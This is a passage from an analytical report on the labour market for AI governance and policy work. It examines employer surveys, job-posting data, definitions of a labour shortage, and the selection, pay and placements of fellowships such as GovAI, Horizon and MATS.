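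Interviewees also mentioned communication. Governance work consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefings. Interviewees said that social skills separated the policy candidates who succeeded from equally good analysts who struggled. This may well be true, but people also tend to say this in hindsight about colleagues they liked.

### Too few people to supervise

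Teichman also finds that a lack of supervision capacity limits hiring. An organisation with no spare capacity can't take on people who need much help, even if it can afford to pay them, so it hires only those who can work alone from the start. Teichman calls this "hyper-selectivity".

Organisations are also cautious about whom they hire, because a poor recruit would use up senior staff's scarce time. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or praise from a colleague who has worked with them. They find degrees, interviews and even publications less informative, and one interviewee complained that every professor says their students are brilliant.

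This is hard on beginners. To get hired, they need to have worked with someone the employer trusts, and few such people have time for them. Fellowships help because a mentor watches the fellow work for several months and can then vouch for them. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, but its interviewees weren't entirely satisfied with fellowships. Some thought three months too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce little research but could screen four or five times as many people.

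Teichman describes the shortage of supervisors as a problem for technical organisations. It may not be as bad in governance, because a senior analyst can correct a junior's briefing in an afternoon, whereas a flawed experiment may waste a month. But a senior analyst can't undo a meeting in which a junior annoyed a committee's staff. There were too few governance interviews to settle the question.

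The interviews support the general claim that supervision limits hiring, but no one in them measured how many hours supervision takes. An office still has to guess whether a graduate would take up 0.3 or 0.5 of a senior colleague's year.

Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had enough senior people to supervise more juniors but couldn't get the extra posts approved, so a programme that trained more mentors would not help them.

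Interviewees also expected AI to reduce their organisations' need for people to do junior technical tasks within two to five years. They said that senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. They expected to need more of what MATS calls "amplifiers", who manage projects and turn technical work into action, especially in governance.

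That is less encouraging than it sounds for a graduate choosing between research and policy, because managing a project across several organisations is rarely a first job. The forecasts also have no track record yet. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, though its broad categories still seemed sound. The remarks about engineers date from late 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

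### The US government

In August 2024, officials and others described a different obstacle at an invitation-only discussion of the US government as an employer of AI talent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held the discussion. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises it without naming the participants or their employers, so readers can't tell who ran an agency's hiring and who had only studied it.

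One participant said that many talented technologists were eager to work for the government, but hiring and onboarding took so long that many of them dropped out. Many others in the room agreed that this delay was the crucial thing to fix. If they are right, a new training programme would mainly add applicants to the same slow hiring process.

People who were hired often found that nobody had planned their work. Agencies hired them to "do AI" and then gave them general information technology tasks that didn't use their skills. Participants wanted agencies to have projects ready before recruits arrived and leaders with time to plan those projects, but many chief AI officers were doing the job on top of another one. One person estimated that the government had failed to identify 20 per cent of the AI talent already on its staff, though the summary gives no basis for the number.

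Most of this concerned people who build or use AI inside agencies, so it applies only partly to those who write and enforce rules for others. But the participants agreed that the government also needed programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI. Policy analysts, like engineers, are likely to be wasted if they have no clear assignment.

Agencies had more trouble keeping people who joined at a high grade. To compete with private pay, they sometimes hired technical staff at GS-13 to GS-15, the top three grades of the ordinary federal scale, and these recruits soon had no further promotions available. Raff had warned of this in 2018. This is a modest argument for hiring people younger, since a graduate who starts several grades lower can expect promotions for years. Those promotions will help only if industry doesn't offer much more in the meantime. Participants suggested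 letting staff rotate in and out of private companies while keeping their government employment and security clearances. Some also praised fellowships that bring people in as a group, because members can share lessons and "commiserate".

The discussion took place while agencies were carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, so it is best read as an account of federal hiring in 2024.

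### Ordinary firms

Banks, retailers and telecoms companies also need people to keep their use of AI within the law. The best figures on their staffing are in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and the company Credo AI. The IAPP sells training and certificates in AI governance. The report draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people from 45 countries and territories, and on case studies supplied by seven companies.

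Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no additional AI governance staff in the next 12 months. The average number needed was 9.8, though a few very large companies raised that figure, and 78 per cent of respondents gave a number between one and ten. But only 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time of the survey.

The difference has several possible explanations. Some firms may have been recruiting under other titles, such as privacy counsel. Others may have wanted staff they couldn't afford. The report is also ambiguous about what the answers measure. It describes them in one place as additional staff and in another as the number of people organisations expect "to task" with AI governance. A firm that planned to give the job to four existing employees could have answered "four" without having a vacancy.

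Part of the talent shortage that firms report is probably a shortage of funds. Among organisations that spent less than $100,000 on AI governance, 6 per cent were recruiting a specialist, compared with 38 per cent of those that spent more than $5 million. The report gives two figures for the share of respondents who struggled to find qualified AI professionals, 23.5 per cent in the text and 31 per cent in a chart. Of the respondents who struggled, 77 per cent also said their AI governance budget was too small, compared with 64 per cent of all respondents.

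More respondents reported gaps in the knowledge of existing staff. Forty-nine per cent said their organisation didn't understand AI and its underlying technologies, and the same share said it didn't understand its compliance obligations. Training these staff would address both gaps without hiring anyone.

Firms often fill the role that way too. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice the legal implications of more advanced AI, in 2018, and it came to run AI governance. Randstad freed up existing employees for the work and hired others with specific skills as it grew. IBM built its team around its privacy office, with project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance. At the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, any employee can join a group that tests AI systems by attacking and defending them, so people can try the work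 without changing jobs.

This leaves few obvious openings for beginners. Larger firms divide the work among specialists, while the IAPP expects smaller ones to start with a senior generalist who understands AI, has worked in risk or compliance, and can turn a law into company policy. When a privacy manager takes over AI governance, a graduate benefits only if the firm then hires someone to do part of the manager's old job.

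*Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that over 80 per cent of privacy professionals had taken on another responsibility alongside their existing work. In a later survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology risk and audit, 65 per cent said their jobs were more stressful than five years before. The most common source of stress was how quickly technology was changing. Managers who are overworked have good reason to want an assistant, but they also have little time to train one.

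Newer publications describe the work in more detail but don't update these staffing figures. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) used a further survey of more than 600 people to describe how firms organise digital governance in general, and left team sizes and recruiting to later publications. *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, September 2026) sorted AI governance jobs into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. The framework, based partly on job profiles from the first half of that year, confirms that no single profession does the work, but it doesn't show which of the eight types firms find hardest to fill.

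Firms also seem to have become less willing to pay. LaLonde and Jones (2026) argue in *Digital Risk Report 2026* that inadequate budgets are holding back recruitment and that many organisations are giving governance and compliance a lower priority, partly because they fear falling behind on AI. If they are right, firms may never have created jobs to meet the needs they reported in 2024.

### How three applicants would fare

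These employers would differ over an applicant such as a computer science graduate who has spent a year running evaluations. A technical safety organisation might want her if a researcher it trusts will vouch for her. A think tank would worry that she has never worked in government. A federal agency of the kind discussed at Georgetown might be glad to hire her, but take so long over the paperwork that she accepts another job. Most ordinary firms wouldn't have a post for her. Her best chance among them would be a firm that runs AI governance from its product development team, since 36 per cent of such firms in the IAPP survey were recruiting.

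A 26-year-old with two years' experience as a legislative aide and enough knowledge of AI would be close to what leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey said they couldn't find. This candidate would still fall well short of BlueDot's policy lead, and a bank would probably prefer someone who has already run a compliance programme.

A 40-year-old privacy lawyer, for example, might be able to start an AI governance job at a bank next month. An AI safety organisation would first want to know whether she cares about the risks from advanced AI and would accept a pay cut. If she were also Dutch and knew the AI field well, she would fit one of the hardest profiles to find in the 80,000 Hours survey.

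No single programme would serve all three. The graduate needs time inside an institution, the aide needs technical knowledge, and the lawyer may need only a reason to move. A count of "people trained in AI governance" would not show these differences.

### How much weight the answers can bear

These studies mostly used hand-picked respondents. MATS picked organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and the Georgetown centre sent out invitations. If the 38 leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had been a random sample of a large field, and half of them had named policy experience, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 34 to 66 per cent. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. The IAPP's sample is much larger, but it surveyed individuals, several of whom could work for the same company. People who answer a survey on governance are also likely to think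 their employer should do more of it.

Agreement between the sources can also be misleading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists governance skills drawn from five posts, and part of the list closely follows the MATS interviews, even in details such as accepting partial wins and coping with frustrating processes. A reader might take these for two independent findings, when both may rest on the same handful of governance interviews. The review acknowledges that most of it relies on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, and that this could bias it in unpredictable ways. It also mentions unpublished evidence, which outsiders cannot check, that employers want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

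A further problem is that hardly any of these employers had to say what they would give up. Any employer would like to hire a former senior official who understands model evaluations, cares deeply about AI risk and will work for a non-profit salary. In economics, a shortage usually means that employers can't find enough people at the going rate of pay. If doubling the salary would bring in three good applicants, the organisation was offering less than the going rate, which isn't a shortage in this sense.

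A better survey would ask employers to choose between candidates. It could ask a think tank whether, for the same money, it would rather have one person with eight years in government or two graduates who each need a day a week of a senior colleague's time. It could then raise the experienced person's salary until the think tank changed its answer. The result would show how much experience is worth to that employer, and whether its hiring is limited by money or by senior staff's time to supervise.

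Employers also know little about how the people they turn down would have performed. A manager who has never hired anyone without government experience can't say how such a person would have done after six months. To find out, an organisation would have to hire a few promising applicants who don't meet one of its usual requirements and compare their work with that of its other hires, ideally without the assessors knowing who was who.

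Employers already have much of the missing information in their files. They could publish how long each vacancy stayed open, how many finalists they considered good enough, and why people declined their offers. A think tank that turned away eight good finalists needs more money or more supervisors, while one that advertised the same job three times without finding a good candidate faces a shortage of qualified people.

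## What job advertisements show

Job advertisements are firmer evidence of demand than employer surveys, because an employer that advertises a job usually has a post to fill and the money to pay for it, while one answering a survey may say it wants people it has no plans to hire. But a large number of advertisements doesn't prove a shortage, and economists have disagreed since the 1950s about what would.

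### What would count as a shortage

Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, count a lack of willing workers at the going rate of pay as a shortage only if it lasts. Suppose ten regulators each want a model evaluator at €70,000 a year, but only six suitable people would accept, leaving four posts unfilled. If the regulators offer €90,000, more people may apply and some regulators may decide not to hire, so the gap closes. It lasts only if something prevents this, such as a fixed pay scale or training that takes years.

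According to Barnow and colleagues, the best sign of a shortage is that vacancies increase and stay open longer. Pay should also rise faster than in jobs with similar requirements. Where there are no vacancy figures, they look at whether employers are advertising more widely, lowering their minimum qualifications, training people or turning down work. They studied four American occupations reputed to have shortages and found none at the time, perhaps because of the recession. Pharmacists had been scarce a few years earlier, when grocery stores were opening pharmacy counters. Then pay rose, posts became harder to fill, and employers wanted fewer pharmacists.

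Shortages are hard to identify even with good statistics. The Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) advised the British government on which mid-skilled jobs should qualify for work visas. The committee tracked pay, vacancies and hours worked since 2019, but these rarely pointed conclusively to a shortage. So it had to rely mainly on written evidence from government departments, which it found generally weak.

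Official statistics have no occupational code for AI governance. They record the people who do it as lawyers, compliance officers, managers and others, so nobody can look up whether their pay has risen faster than that of similar workers.

The closest available figures on how long AI governance posts stay open cover technical jobs at 94 companies. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for them, found that the median advertisement stayed up for 46 days. For jobs evaluating models, the closest to governance, the median was 47. These figures leave out advertisements that were still open, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. They also include no earlier year, so they can't show whether hiring is getting harder. Only a third of current openings on the board stated the pay. Among those, the median range was $210,000 to $325,000, which a regulator has to compete with to hire evaluators.

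### Hard hiring without a skills gap

In 2021 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questioned whether the United States had a general shortage of AI workers. It looked at employment and pay from 2015 to 2019. Both grew extremely fast for computer research scientists, who need years of advanced training, so demand for them probably exceeded supply. Demand for software developers and data scientists was also high, but universities were responding. CSET found no notable gap for project managers and user experience designers.

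Diana Gehlhaus of CSET distinguished a true skills shortage from a local one in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill. In a true shortage, too few people have the skill, often because it takes so long to learn. A local shortage affects one organisation or area, and may be caused by low pay, poor hiring practices, few chances of promotion or unusually specific requirements. The slow federal hiring that participants described in 2024 would cause a local shortage.

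The economist David Autor made a similar point in Tech Brew's *AI Hiring Is Hard, but That Doesn’t Mean There’s a Skills Gap* (2021). He said that employers scramble for talent in any hot new field, but that most AI tools don't take years to learn. He therefore called the situation "qualitatively different from a shortage of surgeons or nuclear engineers", whose training makes supply lag five to ten years behind demand.

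The argument fits some governance work well, though neither Autor nor CSET was discussing governance. A lawyer can probably learn in a few months what a model evaluation measures, and the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey asked for only a few years of policy experience. Employers who offer better pay or a little training should therefore be able to fill junior and mid-level posts fairly soon.

The argument is weaker for senior posts. Someone who can find the flaw in a developer's hacking tests may need training close to that of research scientists, the only group for which CSET thought a shortage was likely. An official can gain experience of running enforcement cases only as fast as the cases proceed. AI governance could easily have enough beginners but too few heads of unit, and a single figure for "the talent gap" would not show this.

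### What 3,654 postings asked for

The largest study of advertisements in the field covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. It has the same author as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The board's staff list jobs that they think could help someone work on the largest risks from AI, and tag each job with its most important skills, usually one to three.

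Research was the most common tag, on 43 per cent of postings. Policy appeared on 24 per cent, software engineering on 21 per cent and information security on 19 per cent. Only 44 postings, about 1 per cent, had the legal tag.

Different kinds of employers wanted quite different people. The UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 postings from public bodies, so the table lists it separately. The figures for other public bodies come from subtracting the institute's postings from the total for public bodies.

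| Employer | Postings | Policy | Research | Another common skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% | Software engineering, 33% |
| Other public bodies | 171 | 75% | 40% | Software engineering, 12% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% | Information security, 49% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 30% | 47% | Outreach, 21% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% | 86% | Information security, 20% |

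This British institute advertised many more software engineering jobs than all the other public bodies on the board combined. AI companies mostly wanted security specialists and engineers. Policy jobs made up only 14 per cent of their postings, but the companies are so large that this still amounts to 90 jobs. Non-profits posted 131 policy jobs, and public bodies other than the institute posted 128. The table covers fewer than half of the postings because the study left many employers unclassified, including many small companies.

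The study's conclusion that the field probably doesn't need to attract lawyers goes too far. A job board devoted to the largest risks will leave out most compliance work at banks and law firms. Its staff may also classify a legal job at a regulator as policy, since 27 of the 44 legal postings also had the policy tag. And the data end in March 2026, five months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which is likely to create work for lawyers at both the Commission and the developers.

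It is also hard to tell how fast demand has grown. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023. But 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings at around that time, so its staff may have been looking harder for such jobs. The organisation says it has also become better at finding jobs in general.

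### Do employers advertise for combined skills?

Employers often say that they want people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The most common pair of tags on the board was research and policy, which appeared together on 414 postings, or 11 per cent, but many of these jobs may need no technical knowledge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that "research" can include policy research.

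The two tags are also so common that they would often appear together by chance. If the board's staff had assigned each tag at random to the same number of postings, about 383 postings would have had both.

Postings tagged with both policy and software engineering would be better evidence of demand for combined skills. If tags had been assigned at random, about 185 postings would have had both. The study's list of the most common combinations goes down to 104 postings and does not include this pair, so there were probably far fewer than 185. Random assignment is a crude comparison, because a posting with only one or two tags has little room for an unusual pair. Still, if many employers were advertising for engineers who also do policy, the pair should be near the top of the list.

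One explanation is that employers want both kinds of knowledge in the same office but not in the same person, as at the AI Office, where engineers and compliance staff work in separate teams. Another is that a policy job may require some technical fluency even if software engineering isn't one of its main skills. Someone could find out by reading the full text of the 890 policy postings and counting how many list an understanding of model evaluations or machine learning among the qualifications.

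The job board has no tag for direct experience of government, so its tags can't confirm the gap that governance interviewees stressed most to MATS Research. The tags are more consistent with employers' reports that chiefs of staff are hard to find. Of the 349 leadership postings, such as directors and heads of department, 52 per cent were tagged with management and 34 per cent with policy, but only 9 per cent with research and 3 per cent with software engineering. A young researcher who hopes to run a governance organisation would benefit from managing a few people first.

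### How many openings suit beginners

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6 per cent) were open to early-career applicants, while about 32 (46 per cent) had explicitly senior titles.

These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule, which the project sets out in *Method & limitations* (2026). A job counts as open to early-career applicants if its title includes a word such as "intern", "fellow", "junior" or "graduate", or if the description requires two years' experience or less. Senior titles include "director" and "principal", but also "manager" and "lead". A plain title such as "Research Engineer" counts as neither.

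Nearly half of the openings, about 33, therefore fell into neither group. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median among those was four years. Some of the 33 employers might have hired a strong graduate, even though the rule did not count their jobs as early-career. If a quarter would have, the early-career share would be about 18 per cent rather than 6.

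AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its figures, if anything, understate how hard it is to enter the field, because organisations often fill senior posts without advertising them. This is a reasonable point about the mix of jobs, but the unmarked jobs remain just as uncertain. The snapshot also covers only a single day in June, so it may miss internships advertised at other times of year.

The sample is very weak evidence about governance jobs in particular. The project's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 51 of the 69 openings were at three research organisations: Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The UK institute had six. GovAI, the only organisation the roster classes under governance, was not yet in the count because software couldn't read its job listings. The project also found a similar early-career share at Anthropic and suggested that the pattern holds across the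 field. But most of Anthropic's jobs aren't in safety, so the similarity may only show that technology companies in general advertise few jobs for beginners.

The 80,000 Hours job board provides some independent support. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours found that most AI-related postings were for people with one to nine years' experience and relatively few were entry-level. It also found few senior jobs, which seems to contradict the snapshot. Much of the difference may come from definitions. The job board classes a job as a policy manager with six years' experience as mid-career, but the snapshot would class the same job as senior because of its title.

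The board's "junior" category, which covers one to four years' experience, was one of the two largest and fastest-growing categories. So the hardest step may be getting the first year or two of experience. Someone with 18 months in a legislator's office could apply for many jobs that were closed to them when they graduated. If so, a few extra posts for people with no experience would open many existing vacancies to people who can't apply for them now.

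Employers who complain of a shortage advertise few jobs for beginners, although Barnow and colleagues expect employers in a shortage to lower requirements and train people, among other responses. Perhaps there are enough juniors already, or the organisations lack people to supervise them. But high requirements don't rule out a shortage. Barnow and colleagues noticed that several occupations with persistently tight labour markets were making entry harder. Pharmacy, for instance, had begun to require a doctorate.

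### The wider market

Most jobs that involve AI governance never appear on AI safety job boards. In *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues (2025), including Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, searched about 4.5 million AI-related American job advertisements from 2018 to 2023, collected by the labour-market company Lightcast, for 30 skills related to ethics and 58 related to governance. They found ethics skills in 388,107 advertisements and governance skills in 367,439; 114,913 advertisements had both.

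From this they concluded that employers seek more than 100,000 people with such skills each year. The share of AI postings that listed these skills rose from about 6 per cent in 2018 to about 10 per cent in 2023. AI postings as a whole fell sharply in 2023, almost to their 2018 level, but those for ethics and governance held up better. Demand was highest in finance and insurance, where governance postings made up 0.53 per cent of all advertisements in 2018, 1.04 per cent in 2022 and 0.83 per cent in 2023.

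To find out which skills set these jobs apart, Wiese and colleagues calculated a location quotient for each type of skill:

LQ = (k / n) ÷ (P / N)

Here n is the number of governance postings and k is the number of those that list the skill. N is the number of postings of every kind, and P is the number of those that list it. If 20 per cent of governance postings listed project management and 10 per cent of all postings did, the quotient would be 2. A quotient above 1 means that the skill is more common in governance postings than in postings overall.

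The distinctive skills in governance jobs included project management, risk management, legal compliance, policy analysis and data management. Science, research and technical skills were more prominent in ethics jobs. This supports what firms told the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that the work needs people who can both run a compliance process and understand the technology.

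The figure of 100,000 is not a count of AI governance jobs, because the search terms included "compliance", "risk management" and "privacy". A bank advertising for a data scientist who knows about credit risk could count as seeking AI governance skills. Environmental regulation also appears among the distinctive skills for governance, which suggests the search picked up compliance work that has little to do with governing AI. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't fully separate specialists from people for whom governance is a small part of the job. Their accepted manuscript also gives the same five percentages for the leading ethics occupations as for the leading governance occupations. This looks like a copying error, so neither set is safe to use.

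Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched advertisements from 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". In the year to March 2025, these phrases appeared in an average of 0.9 per cent of AI-related postings. The American figure was 1 per cent, about a tenth of what Wiese and colleagues found for 2023. The two studies used different data and years, but most of the difference probably comes from Indeed's narrower search terms.

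The narrower figure is probably closer to the number of jobs in which AI governance is a large part of the work. Even that figure may be too high, because some companies mention responsible AI in advertisements to improve their image.

The job site Indeed found no tendency for countries with stricter AI laws to have more of these jobs, which suggests that regulation is not creating most of them. The share was 1.7 per cent in the Netherlands, which had little AI legislation by Indeed's measure, and 1.2 per cent in Britain, which had more. But large companies often publish the same advertisement in several countries, which would hide the effect of national laws. The data also end before most of the EU's AI Act applied, so they show little about how enforcement has affected hiring since.

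For Europe in 2026, Indeed has published only a broader count of jobs with AI in the title. In the first quarter, 288 types of job in Germany had at least five such postings, as did 160 in Britain and 138 in France. Many were existing jobs with AI added to the title, such as a German HR manager who would use AI to work more efficiently. These figures don't measure how many employers wanted someone to govern AI, and counting every such title as an AI job would exaggerate demand.

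### What advertisements miss

Many senior people get their jobs without answering an advertisement. 80,000 Hours says that employers often tell it they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, but that these roles may never be advertised. Organisations that hire mainly through recommendations from trusted colleagues have little reason to advertise. Counts of job advertisements will therefore tend to understate demand for experienced people, and graduates who rely on job boards will get a misleading picture of who gets hired.

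The number of postings also differs from the number of jobs. One advertisement may be for five people, and an employer may advertise one job several times. The study of 3,654 postings could not measure how often this happened but describes it as unlikely to change the results much. It probably doesn't change the ranking of skills, but it matters a great deal for measuring a shortage, because the jobs that employers have to advertise again may be the ones that are hard to fill. A job board could help to identify those jobs by tracking repeated postings and asking employers whether they had failed to find anyone or had hired a second person.

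Advertisements leave out some skills because employers take them for granted, and others because they would look strange. For example, an advertisement is unlikely to list bravery, but Wiese and colleagues mention earlier work arguing that AI ethicists need it. An ethicist may have to advise a company to give up a profitable product.

Advertisements also don't show how many people applied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Plenty of people are evidently willing to work at the going wage, so whether there is a shortage depends on how reasonable those expectations are.

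The hardest jobs to count are those that nobody has funded. In 1959 the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron described a "social demand shortage", in which every employer can fill its posts but society would be better off with more people doing the work. A regulator with a small budget may have no vacancies and still be unable to read half the safety reports it receives. If the EU's 2027 budget doesn't pay for the extra posts proposed for the AI Office, the office won't advertise them, and training more candidates won't help it.

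## Who is trained and where they go: records of courses and fellowships

Most advertised jobs in AI governance ask for some experience, and people without any often try to get it through a fellowship. The organisations that run fellowships publish a fair amount about how they select people and what their alumni do next. These are the fullest public records of who enters the field, but they are much less useful for judging what the fellowships achieve.

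### Degrees and short courses

People come to AI governance with different degrees. *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists the 28 people in the latest cohort at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Seven have or are taking a degree in computing, three a law degree, and another three a master's in public policy. The others include a Marine Corps pilot, several philosophers and a British diplomat who once built neural networks at NASA.

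Few of the fellows studied technology and policy together. One who did holds degrees in economics, political science and data science, and another, a second-year undergraduate, is majoring in mathematics and political science. More often, a fellow studied one subject and worked in the other. One computer science graduate, for example, now works on EU policy at a Brussels think tank. Some American universities offer joint degrees, such as law with public policy, which usually take four years instead of five. Even so, they are a slow way to meet a new need, since a student who started one in 2023, before the EU had passed the AI Act, will graduate in 2027.

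These biographies describe people IAPS chose, so they can't show whether a law graduate has a better chance of a career in the field than a programmer.

The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey most often recommended BlueDot's short courses, followed by the Talos, MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal fellowships, in that order. Well-known programmes tend to be named more often whatever their quality, so the order may be a poor measure of how well each one teaches.

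Some fellowships also refer rejected applicants to BlueDot. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from 20 organisations, almost half of which recommended BlueDot. This advice is useful for newcomers, but many applicants have already taken the course.

The same post arranges programmes in a grid by how much preparation they require. Introductory courses are near the bottom, mentored fellowships such as GovAI's and Talos's are above them, and Horizon, TechCongress and IAPS are at the top. The author filled in the grid with help from the AI model Claude and admits that the placings are "somewhat vibes based". Admissions don't follow the grid very closely, since IAPS took a second-year undergraduate in 2026.

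### Three months at GovAI

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs a research fellowship in London, and its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes the selection process. Candidates send a written application, and those who pass take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. They then do a paid, remote work test in January, followed by a final interview in February. GovAI announces its decisions in March. It looks for clear writing and reasoning, relevant expertise, good judgement about which questions are worth researching, and openness to feedback. It doesn't require a degree, but it expects the most promising candidates to have done graduate study, research or policy work.

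The fellowship ran from 8 June to 28 August. Fellows were to spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then choose a project with a supervisor, whom they met weekly. The project could lead to anything from a journal article to an op-ed. Fellows also attended seminars, questioned visiting experts and commented on one another's drafts. GovAI paid each of them £12,000, about £1,000 a week, plus travel to London, and could sponsor a three-month visa.

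A fellow might spend the summer working out what evidence a regulator should demand when a developer reports that its model failed a set of hacking tests. By August her supervisor will be able to vouch for her, which matters a great deal to the employers MATS interviewed. She will know a lot about that question, but she may never have watched an agency make a decision.

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a version of the fellowship closer to office work. GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project, and in summer 2026 the partners included the UK AI Security Institute. Earlier fellows wrote memos for policies then under development, ran events or designed training for policymakers. The track suits people with a background in communications, operations or programme management, which GovAI lists among the roles most in demand.

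Other research fellowships are similar. Pivotal brings about 25 people to London for nine weeks, and each works with an outside mentor and a research manager. It offers strong projects up to six months of further funding, and approved about 90 per cent of extensions in its last cohort. MATS covers governance as well as technical research. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel.

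### A placement in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a placement fellowship for people who understand AI, biotechnology or another new technology. It pays them to work full-time in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for charitable donors, less than 1 per cent of AI PhD graduates enter government.

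Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* describes how the 2027 cohort is selected, trained and placed. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Those selected train online and part-time from January to March, so that they can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Most get more than one offer and start work in the summer.

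Horizon pays the fellows, but the host decides what they do and supervises them. Daily work therefore varies a lot, since past hosts include the Senate Commerce Committee, the Department of State and the Carnegie Endowment. The terms also depend on experience:

| Level | Typical experience | Length | Base salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
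| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Every fellow also receives $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development, and some can renew for a second term.

The last column bears on whether fellowships can put beginners into government. A new graduate who wins a place with Horizon spends six months at a think tank, where she will learn a lot about policy but won't get the direct government experience that employers say technically strong candidates lack. Horizon's posts in agencies and Congress go to people with several years' experience or a doctorate. Some of those with doctorates may have done no other work, but most of these fellows would not count as entry-level under the usual cut-off of two years' experience.

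TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and Talos, which focuses on European policy, also puts more weight on placements than on research.

### How hard it is to get in

MATS publishes the most detailed admissions figures. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives some figures in two job advertisements. *Program Director (Talent)*, from January 2026, mentions "well over 1,000" applications to the latest fellowship round, and *Senior Program Associate* gives the size of the 2026 cohort as 35.

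| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026, everyone | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| MATS, chose policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MATS, chose technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Horizon, 2026 cohort | Well over 1,000 | 35 | Under 3.5% |
| Pivotal, typical cohort | About 830, if 3% get in | About 25 | About 3% |

MATS applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap. Someone who chose both policy and empirical research and then joined a technical project still counts among the 17. The number of people who did governance work at MATS that summer may therefore be well below 37.

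Policy and strategy applicants to MATS did worse than empirical research applicants at the last stage of selection. An AI model screened out clearly unsuitable applications and scored the rest, then mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them. About 45 per cent of policy and strategy applicants reached the mentors, compared with 38 per cent of empirical research applicants. But mentors ranked only 15 per cent of the policy applicants they saw, compared with 23 per cent of the empirical ones. Either a shortage of policy mentors or a weaker set of policy applicants would produce this pattern. Readers could tell which if MATS published the number of mentors on each track.

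A programme's 3 per cent acceptance rate can understate the share of applicants who get a fellowship somewhere, because many people apply to several programmes. For example, if 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, and each has 30 places, each fellowship accepts 3 per cent of its applicants. If nobody takes more than one place, 150 people get in, which is 15 per cent.

Programmes with low acceptance rates can still have empty places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most governance fellowships had plenty of applicants, yet at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. Perhaps too few applicants met the basic requirements. Selection is also partly luck, since staff have little time to read each application and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. A programme that leaves places empty may therefore be turning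 away some applicants who would have done well.

### How many people finish each year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, counting only those run by the community concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its best guess is that the number of people who complete them each year is in the "mid-hundreds". Far more people, 2,000 to 2,500, are expected to finish technical research fellowships in 2026.

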